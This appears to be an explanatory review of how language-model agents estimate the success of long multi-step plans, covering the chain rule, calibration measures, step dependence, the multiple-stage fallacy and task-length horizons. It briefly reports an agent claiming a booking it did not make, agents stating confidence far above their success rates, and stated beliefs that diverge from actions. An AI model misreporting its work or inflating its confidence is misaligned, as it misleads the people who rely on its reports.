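# Do language model agents correctly compound uncertainty across long multi-step plans?

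## What would it mean for an agent to compound uncertainty correctly?

A plan that needs every step to succeed is less likely to succeed than any single step, as long as each step can fail. Compounding uncertainty means working out how much less likely. If a plan has twenty independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An agent that estimates 98% for each step will get 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Its error of three percentage points per step becomes an error of 31 points for the whole plan, so it expects success from a plan that will probably fail.

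An "agent" here is a language model, a program trained to predict text, that works on a task in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or querying a database, reads the result, and chooses again. A step is one such action, or one part of a plan that can succeed or fail. The trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and results on one task. Repairing software may take an agent dozens of steps, and the person assigning the task would want to know the joint success probability, which is the probability that the whole plan reaches its goal.

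### What counts as success

Whether a whole plan succeeds depends on the state of the world, not on what the agent reports. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. A booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

Steps are harder to grade. An agent can open the wrong file, notice, and open the right one, so a plan can succeed despite a failed step. It can also complete step three in a way that makes step nine impossible. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two conventions for grading steps. The local convention grades a step by its own immediate goal. An observer can often check that on the spot, but if the agent can repair failures later, plan success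 is no longer equivalent to every step succeeding. The survival convention counts a step as a success if the trajectory so far can still lead to the goal. Plan success then follows from step success by definition, but nobody watching the run can directly observe whether the goal is still reachable.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has the agent attach to each step the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The steps themselves are not graded, because several different actions may be right at the same point in a long task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, use a similar quantity, P(IS), short for "probability that I succeed". They define it relative to the information available, which may be a task description alone, a half-finished run, or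 a finished piece of code. The correct probability changes with that information. In the twenty-step plan it is 36% at the outset and 60% once the first ten steps have gone well, so an agent whose estimate stayed at 36% throughout would also be compounding wrongly.

### The conjunction rule and the chain rule

Two laws constrain these numbers. The conjunction rule holds that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone or B alone, because every case in which both happen is a case in which each happens. Judging "A and B" more probable than one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy. The chain rule gives the actual figure:

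P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of finding the cause of a bug and, once it has found the cause, a 90% chance of writing a fix that works. The chance that it does both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The second factor has to be the probability of writing a working fix given that the agent has found the cause. The overall probability of writing a working fix can be used instead only if the two events are independent.

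The rule extends to any number of steps. Lin and colleagues write it in terms of the hazard, the probability of failing at the next step given that nothing has failed so far. If the hazards for steps 1 to T are λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_T, the joint success probability is (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_T), or (1 − λ)^T when the hazard is constant. At a constant hazard of 5%, this probability falls below one half at the fourteenth step. Evaluators often express an agent's endurance as a time horizon instead, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds with a given probability such as 50%. A product estimate is any estimate of joint success made by multiplying the success probabilities of the steps. It is exact when calculated from the true hazards (under either convention, if failures are final). When the step probabilities are judged separately and the steps depend on one another,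 it can be too high or too low.

### Four abilities that come apart

An agent can misjudge the uncertainty in a long plan in several ways, which researchers test with different experiments. It may get the arithmetic wrong even when given all the numbers. Its probabilities for related claims may lack coherence, which requires them to obey the laws of probability but not to match the facts. It may be miscalibrated about single steps, so that steps it gives a 70% chance of success do not succeed 70% of the time. It may also be miscalibrated about whole plans.

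Suppose four agents face many plans like the one above, each with twenty independent steps and a true success rate of 95% per step. All four know the steps are independent.

| Stated for each step | Stated for the plan | Coherent | Calibrated on steps | Calibrated on plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | yes | yes | yes |
| 98% | 67% | yes | no | no |
| 95% | 80% | no | yes | no |
| 98% | 36% | no | no | yes |

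The agent in the last row might have based its 36% on how often similar plans had succeeded, without looking at the steps. Any of the four agents could get a perfect score on a multiplication test, since a model that can multiply twenty numbers on request may still not do so when asked how likely a plan is to work.

Actual models show the same split between calculating and judging. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models for the probability of a claim and, in separate calls, for the component probabilities that determine it. For example, if the truth of a report depends on whether its source is careful, the direct answer should equal the average of the answers for a careful and a careless source, weighted by how likely each is. Potash measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On artificial problems that stated every number, no model's average gap exceeded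 0.055, roughly one and a half percentage points near 50%. On problems that gave only words such as "usually", and where the claim was a conjunction of several sub-claims, the gap reached 0.64 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5. A gap of 0.80 is equivalent to moving from 50% to 69%. DeepSeek V4-Pro, however, was persistently off on a few problems even when given all the numbers. Averaged over the whole test, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed within two percentage points of the probabilities implied by their component answers.

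Incoherence matters in practice because anyone who bets at incoherent probabilities can be exposed to a guaranteed loss. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models about future stock returns and treated the answers as betting prices. One unusually incoherent set of answers gave 40.00% to a return in one range, 38.33% to the adjoining range, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined, although the parts add up to only 78.33%. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each part for a total of about 0.261 and sell a third of a unit on the combination for about 0.272. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.011 whatever the market does.

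However, a coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Calibration does not guarantee coherence. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, give the example of a system that assigns a 70% probability that the evidence supports a claim and, in the same case, a 60% probability that it does not. A calibration test that includes only one form of each question will miss the contradiction.

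### Ten predictions, scored

Suppose a model estimates that it has a 90% chance of completing each of five plans, and it completes three. It estimates a 60% chance for each of another five, and completes one.

Overconfidence is the mean stated probability minus the observed success rate, when that difference is positive. Here the mean is 75% and the success rate is 40%, so overconfidence is 35 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The gaps are 30 and 40 points, so ECE is 0.35. The two measures match only because the model is overconfident in both groups. If it had given the first five plans 20% and the last five 60%, its mean would have equaled the success rate. Overconfidence would then be zero, but ECE would be 0.40.

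The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure 0. Lower scores are better. A plan given a 90% chance of success contributes 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The average over all ten plans is 0.325.

Discrimination is a separate property, defined as how well confidence separates plans that succeed from plans that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The success has higher confidence in 12 pairs and the two tie in 10, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

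Two other forecasters judge the same ten plans. One gives every plan a 40% chance of success, which is the base rate, or overall success rate. The other sorts the plans exactly as the model did but assigns 60% and 20% where the model assigned 90% and 60%.

| Stated probabilities | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five plans, 60% for five | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.71 |
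| 40% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 60% for five plans, 20% for five | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated and beats the overconfident model on the Brier score, but it doesn't help someone decide which of the ten plans to attempt, because it gives them all the same 40%. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use such a forecaster in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that calibration cannot be the only test. They add that calibration always holds relative to some set of cases. Here, 40% is right for the ten plans together, but 20 points too low for the first five and 20 points too high for the rest.

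A decomposition that Lin and colleagues take from Allan Murphy's 1973 work shows how the Brier score combines these qualities. The score equals a term that depends only on the base rate (0.24 here), minus a credit for telling easy cases from hard ones (0.04 for the two forecasters that sort the plans, zero for the one that always says 40%), plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.125 for the overconfident model, zero for the other two). The score also rewards honest forecasts. If a plan's true chance is p and the forecaster states c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c equals p. Hathidara trains agents with this score because an agent rewarded this way gains nothing from exaggerating.

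The same formula shows why tests on single steps can miss a serious problem. Stating 98% for a step whose true chance is 95% adds 0.0009 to the expected score. Stating 67% for the resulting plan, when its true chance is 36%, adds about 0.096, roughly a hundred times as much.

### How to get a probability out of a model

All of these measures need a numerical estimate of the model's confidence, and there are several ways to get one. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares four on the same questions: the model's internal token probabilities, how often it repeats an answer, the percentage it states, and the hedging words it uses.

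Asking an agent for its confidence is the simplest method, and it suits agents because it needs only text. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for a number from 0 to 100 before the work, at three points during it, and afterwards, and found that the estimates were far above the agents' success rates. If an agent uses hedges such as "I am not very sure", human raters or a second model must map each phrase to a number. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that both kinds of report may reflect a learned communication style rather than how certain the model is.

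Token probabilities come from inside the model, which produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. A researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compute P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). The researcher can also average the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, but Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that this average can be unstable. Across five models and four sets of questions, they held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, and the average token confidence went from 0.149 to 0.732. An agent's action may also have a low token probability simply because several other actions would have worked equally well, so the probability need not track the chance of success.

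Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and using the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. Matta and colleagues note that this assumes variation between samples reflects the model's uncertainty about the world, when it actually comes from the random way the model generates text. Agreement is also hard to define for actions, since two differently worded database queries can return the same result. Sampling whole trajectories also takes more computation as they get longer.

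Researchers can also infer a model's probability from its choices. If a model accepts a bet at some odds and refuses it at slightly worse ones, those odds show roughly how likely it takes the outcome to be. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 each from medicine, a game of hidden roles and social science. The questions included direct requests for a probability as well as decisions, thresholds and bets, and the study tested whether a single underlying probability could predict all the responses. For the most capable models, a single probability predicted the responses well, and the probability the model stated was a fairly good measure of it. The fit was much poorer for weaker models.

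*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that the choice probabilities a model stated differed from those its choices implied. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for this kind of mismatch. If the stated probability is the belief behind an action, then someone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the outcome from seeing the action. Stated probabilities can still be used, and for the best models they may be the most practical measure available, but these results mean they need checking against behaviour.

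The method used to measure confidence can also change whether a model appears to compound uncertainty correctly. Li and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B for the probability of a statement and of its negation, which should sum to one. The sums were off by 0.293 on average with token probabilities and by 0.122 with stated probabilities. Matta and colleagues tested the chain rule on two-part questions by comparing a model's confidence in the whole with the product of its confidence in the parts. The two differed by 0.257 on average with repeated sampling and by only 0.060 with stated confidence. The smaller gap is weak evidence of good compounding, because the model stated confidence near 100% for almost everything, and the product of two such values is also near 100%.

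## When is it right to multiply the probabilities of the steps?

In the earlier plan of twenty steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, so multiplying the probabilities gives the whole plan a 36% chance of success. The actual chance depends on how the failures are related. If the only possible failure is a server outage that hits 5% of runs and ruins every step, the plan succeeds in 95% of runs. If every run instead contains exactly one failure, equally likely to fall on any of the twenty steps, each step still succeeds in 95% of runs, but the plan never succeeds.

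A step's marginal probability is its success rate over all runs, regardless of what happens at the other steps. The joint probability that every step succeeds is at most the smallest marginal probability, and at least one minus the sum of the steps' failure probabilities (or zero, if that sum is more than one). These limits, called the Fréchet bounds, are very wide for long plans. If each of twenty steps has a marginal probability of 95%, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

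The chain rule gives the right answer in both cases because it multiplies conditional probabilities. With the outage, the first step succeeds 95% of the time. If it does, the server must be up, so the other nineteen steps are certain to succeed and the product is 0.95 × 1 × 1 × … = 0.95. With exactly one failure per run, the first step succeeds with probability 19/20. If it does, the failure must be in one of the remaining nineteen steps, so the second succeeds with probability 18/19, and so on. If the first nineteen steps all succeed, the last is certain to fail, so the product is zero.

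Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the exact probability that every step succeeds, however the steps are related. Multiplying marginal probabilities gives the same answer if each step is as likely to succeed when all earlier steps have succeeded as it is overall, which independence guarantees. Otherwise, the result is exact only if errors at different steps happen to cancel. The difference matters in practice because people usually have marginals. A developer may know how often an agent's database queries succeed, but not how often they succeed after eleven successful steps.

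### Calibrated steps do not make a calibrated plan

Lin and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that an agent can be perfectly calibrated about every step while the product of its step confidences is higher or lower than the plan's probability of success. Their proof uses two steps that depend on the same fair coin flip. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so an agent that gives each step 50% is calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the plan succeeds with probability 1/2. If step one succeeds only on heads and step two only on tails, the agent is still calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the plan cannot succeed.

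For two steps a single extra number closes the gap. Write p₁ and p₂ for the marginals and ρ for the correlation between the two outcomes, which is positive when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.9, the product is 0.81. If ρ = 0.5, the formula adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, giving 0.855. The Fréchet bounds, max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) and min(p₁, p₂), are 0.80 and 0.90, so dependence can raise the joint probability by up to nine percentage points above the product but lower it by at most one. Under independence, both steps fail together in only 1% of runs, which leaves little overlap to remove. If the failures coincided completely, 9% more of all runs would succeed. The lower bound also means that ρ cannot fall below −1/9 here.

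When a plan has three or more steps, finding no correlation between any two of them is not enough to justify multiplying their probabilities. For example, suppose a plan depends on two fair coin tosses. Step one succeeds if the first coin lands heads, step two if the second lands heads, and step three if the coins match. Any two of these steps are independent, and the product of the three probabilities is 1/8. But the plan succeeds whenever both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4. If step three instead requires the coins to differ, the product is still 1/8, but the plan never succeeds.

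Proposition 2 handles plans of any length by comparing each step with the whole record before it. Let p_k be the marginal probability that step k succeeds, q_k the probability that it succeeds given that all earlier steps did, R_k the probability that the first k steps all succeed, and R the joint success probability of all T steps. Then

R − p₁p₂…p_T = Σ (q₁…q_{k−1}) (q_k − p_k) (p_{k+1}…p_T), summed over k = 2 to T

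In words, every step after the first contributes its own gap between conditional and marginal success, scaled down by the chance of a clean run up to that point and by the marginals of the steps still to come. None of the scaling factors exceeds one, so the total error is at most the sum of the absolute gaps |q_k − p_k|. Each gap in turn depends on ρ_k, the correlation between success at step k and a clean record before it:

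q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

In the two-step example, the gap is 0.5 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.05, so the second step succeeds 95% of the time when the first has succeeded. The probability that both succeed is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, as before.

The bound stops being useful on a long plan. The last square root grows as clean records become rare, so the same correlation produces a larger gap at later steps. Lin and colleagues work through a plan of twenty steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The multiplier on ρ_k is 0.10 at step two and about 0.76 at step twenty, and the multipliers for all the steps add up to 7.97. Once the correlation reaches about 0.13 at every step, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. The bound is this loose because it discards the scaling factors, which are small late in a plan. The equation stays exact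 at any length, but it requires conditional probabilities estimated from runs that reached step k without a failure. Only about 135 of a thousand runs of this plan would reach step twenty with a clean record.

### Two ways to label a step

Both propositions assume that failures are final, so the plan succeeds exactly when every step does. They don't specify whether a step counts as a success if it meets its own goal (the local convention) or if the plan can still succeed after it (the survival convention), and the coin example depends on that choice.

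When the two steps need opposite results from the coin, step one meets its immediate goal only on heads, and heads guarantees that step two fails. The survival convention therefore counts step one as a failure on heads as well as tails. Under this convention, step one's true success probability is zero, so an agent that gives it 50% is no longer calibrated. Lin and colleagues conclude that the local convention causes the mismatch between steps and plan and that the survival convention removes it.

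That conclusion is too strong if the numbers being multiplied are still marginals. When both steps need the coin to land heads, the survival labels are the same as the local ones, because both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. An agent that gives each step 50% is therefore calibrated under either convention, but the product is 1/4 and the true probability that the plan succeeds is 1/2. The survival convention does guarantee that the chain rule applies to the step labels even when an agent can repair some failures. But nobody can observe those labels during a run, and, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, estimating them is as hard as estimating whether the plan will succeed.

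### How strongly do agents' steps depend on one another?

There are at least two reasons to expect positive dependence. An early mistake, such as misreading a file, can spoil later steps that rely on it. Harder tasks also have more failures at every step, even if no mistake causes another. Lin and colleagues found few direct measurements elsewhere and made two of their own.

Their experiment with chained questions removes nearly every source of dependence. They gave the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chains of four unrelated questions from either GSM8K (school-level maths problems) or TriviaQA (trivia questions). A chain succeeded if all four answers were right. The model answered the questions either in one shared context, where it could see its earlier work, or in four separate contexts. Each of the four combinations of dataset and context setup had 150 chains.

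| Condition | Accuracy per question | Product of accuracies | Chains fully correct | Correlation between errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared context | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) |
| GSM8K, separate contexts | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA, shared context | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA, separate contexts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) |

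Multiplying the observed accuracies works well here. The only clear departure is for maths problems in a shared context, where chains succeeded 4.8 points more often than the product, within the 9.5 points that Proposition 2 allows. Lin and colleagues treat this result cautiously because the interval barely excludes zero, it is the only positive result among four conditions, and they did not correct for testing all four. Reasoning might carry over from one maths problem to the next, but the design cannot separate that effect from other differences between maths and trivia. No question needed the answer to an earlier one, so correlations near zero are expected and provide little evidence about agents.

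The second measurement comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which an agent has to find objects and move them around. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of 134 games, with at most 50 steps per episode. ALFWorld includes a hand-written planner that calculates how many steps remain from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not increase that number. Because the agent played most games several times, they could compare runs of the same game to separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of some games being harder.

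The correlation between whether a step succeeded and whether all the steps before it had was 0.079 across all games and 0.035 within games. The effect of these small correlations grew over many steps. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gave a 49.0% chance of getting through twenty steps without a backward move, but the actual figure was 62.2%. At fifty steps, the product was 13.9% and the actual figure was 27.4%. These figures don't measure task completion. Both gaps were within the bound of Proposition 2, but by fifty steps the bound had grown to 0.757, which rules out very little.

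The dependence between steps looks much stronger under some definitions of a correct step than under others. Lin and colleagues tried two other definitions and repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, an older and weaker model. The table gives within-game correlations with 95% intervals.

| A step is correct if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| it does not lengthen the remaining plan | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
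| the simulator accepts the action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| it makes progress towards the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

About 96% of steps succeed under the most lenient definition, so there are few failures from which to measure a correlation. Under the other two definitions, dependence between steps is clearly positive for both models and stronger than any dependence in the chained questions. This fits the idea that dependence arises when later steps use the results of earlier ones.

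The evidence is still limited to one simulator and two fairly small models, and it relies on the planner's definitions of progress. The Llama results also leave out 3 of 16 batches of episodes, which the researchers discarded because the planner took too long. The direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size. If dependence between steps is usually positive, multiplying their accurate marginal probabilities will tend to give too low an estimate. An agent whose product is far too high must then have another problem, most obviously overconfidence about the steps. In the same study, the agents' stated confidence in whole tasks was often well above their success rates.

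### What recovery does to the product

The calculations above assume that one failed step makes the whole plan fail. Agents can often retry, and this changes the plan's chance of success more than the correlations above do. If each of the twenty independent steps has a 95% chance of success, and the agent notices 80% of its failures and retries those steps once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988. The whole plan then succeeds with probability 0.988²⁰, or about 79%, compared with 36% without retries.

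Multiplication is still correct here, as long as "success" at a step includes success after a retry. Multiplying first-attempt success rates would give the wrong answer. The size of the error depends on how many failures the agent notices and on whether a retry is more likely to succeed than the original attempt.

| Failures noticed | Retry succeeds | Success per step | Success over twenty steps |
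|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 95.0% | 36% |
| 50% | 95% | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 50% | 97.0% | 54% |
| 80% | 95% | 98.8% | 79% |
| all | 95% | 99.75% | 95% |

A retry that succeeds only half the time is realistic, because the cause of the failure, such as a wrong belief about how a program works, may still be there. More retries don't help much if the agent misses the failures. If it notices 80% of them, the plan in the example would succeed only 81% of the time, even with unlimited retries.

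Retries also use up actions. In the example, they add less than one action on average, but an agent limited to exactly twenty actions would have no room for any, so its chance of success would still be 36%. In ALFWorld, agents often recovered from a mistake but still failed the task. Lin and colleagues found 201 Qwen episodes with at least one backward move. In 60% of them, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake, but it completed the task in only 10%. For Llama, the figures were 63% and 8%. Their totals imply that episodes without a backward move succeeded about 78% of the time for Qwen and 71% for Llama.

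Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. That is plausible given the 50-step limit, but harder games probably produce both more mistakes and more failures, and comparing episodes with and without mistakes cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, knowing that an agent "usually recovers" is not enough to justify a high estimate of its plan's chance of success.

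### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can make success look much less likely than it is, and ignoring recovery is one way this happens. The best-known example is a political forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. The reference article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

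Trump passed the first four stages. By the original reasoning, he should then have had a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at about 74%. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case to describe a general error in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, assigns each a probability, and multiplies them to get a misleadingly small number. He gives three causes for the error.

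One cause of error is using marginal probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones. A candidate who has won the early states is stronger than anyone thought, so his chances at the later stages should be higher. Yudkowsky adds that people who know this rule still tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one. Another cause is treating a stage as necessary when there are other ways to reach the goal. The last is a preference for moderate probabilities. The markets' 74% required about a 90% chance at one remaining stage and 80% at the other, which would have sounded overconfident in advance. But a forecaster who avoids such numbers can make anything look unlikely by adding stages. If every step of the twenty-step plan has a true chance of 95% and a cautious forecaster never goes above 85%, the product is at most 4% when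 it should be 36%.

Silver later agreed that his number had been too low, though not by as much as the outcome might suggest. A passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) gives 10% or 15% as a reasonable estimate. A modest change is enough to reach that range, since six stages at 70% each come to about 12%. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) describes a check that Silver could have made at the time, which was to add up the chances of all seventeen candidates. Each faced a similar series of hurdles. If each had a 2% chance, the total would be 34%, but it should have been close to 100% because one of them was almost certain to win.

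Yudkowsky advised never reasoning this way, but his critics have the stronger argument here. His other example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that his probabilities had always been conditional, each being the chance of a particular failure given that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. He had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far more likely than any other. He admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure, and he agreed that it is hard to fully imagine a world where the earlier stages have succeeded.

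Kaufman also defended the method itself, arguing that breaking a large estimate into steps makes people think about each one. This helps against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. He mentions businesses that estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at which people move from one stage to the next. He thinks such estimates do much better than guesses at the overall rate, although he gives no data. The example suits his case because those rates are already conditional. For instance, a shop measures the share of people who pay among those who have already filled a basket. It can also measure these rates on thousands of visitors, which nobody could do for the Republican nomination.

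People who know about the multiple-stage fallacy can still commit it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe in stages and got about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI researcher Nate Soares made his own quick estimates for the stages, which came to 77%. He thought this was still a bit too low, partly because he had not properly allowed for the fallacy and partly because a catastrophe could happen without all the stages.

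*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of the error Yudkowsky described, in which a long list of ways for something to happen makes it look too likely. If an agent has ten independent fallback options, the chance that at least one works is 65% if each has a 10% chance, but only 26% if each has a 3% chance. Reluctance to use extreme probabilities can therefore make an agent overestimate the chance that one of its backups will work, just as it can make an agent underestimate the chance that a long chain of steps will succeed.

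This makes it harder to tell whether people or models rate a long chain of steps too highly. van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's point about conditional probabilities may help explain why people appear not to multiply. Someone who expects a plan that has passed five steps to pass the sixth may be treating the steps as related, as they often are. A high estimate for the whole chain is therefore clear evidence of a mistake only if the steps are independent and the person or model has been told so, or if the estimate exceeds the probability of the least likely step, which is impossible however the steps are related.

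## How fast does agents' real success fall as tasks get longer?

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and cannot repair a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps is p^H. Setting p^H equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent's chance falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in step accuracy matter more than they seem to. The table shows the most steps an agent can complete with at least the stated probability.

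| Accuracy per step | 50% chance | 80% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 95% | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| 99% | 68 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 223 | 10 |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it lets an agent complete plans about ten times as long with the same overall chance of success. When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the plan length. The ratio between the plan lengths for two overall success rates hardly depends on p. For example, a plan with an 80% chance of success can be about a third as long as one with a 50% chance, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32.

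### Step accuracy falls during a long run

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The main tests used open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

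All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Falling below 50% by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn.

The researchers also graded each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even when that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the run went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes, which remained in the conversation. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length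 alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

The Qwen3 models did not self-condition when they were allowed to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the pattern of earlier answers. Another possible reason is that the conversation no longer contained the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each turn afresh. Hiding older turns also helped models that answered without writing out their reasoning. Telling models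 to recheck their totals gave mixed results.

Self-conditioning cannot cause an agent's first mistake, because there is no earlier mistake to copy. If any error is fatal, only the harm from length affects the chance of success. Self-conditioning matters for plans that allow repairs, since it makes further errors more likely when the agent needs to recover. The researchers read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld looked like self-conditioning. These shares are rough, because deciding why an agent failed takes a lot of interpretation.

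Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. When asked to add many numbers at once, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate were constant, that would be about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These 2025 models could follow simple instructions for a long time, so their failures on much shorter real tasks must have had other causes as well.

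### How long a task can agents complete?

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

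To estimate a horizon, METR runs an agent several times on each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals have timed themselves on many of the tasks, and METR estimates the human time for the rest. METR (2026) then fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of human length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1 and less when the curve is flatter.

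For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. In May 2026, METR added an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few long tasks.

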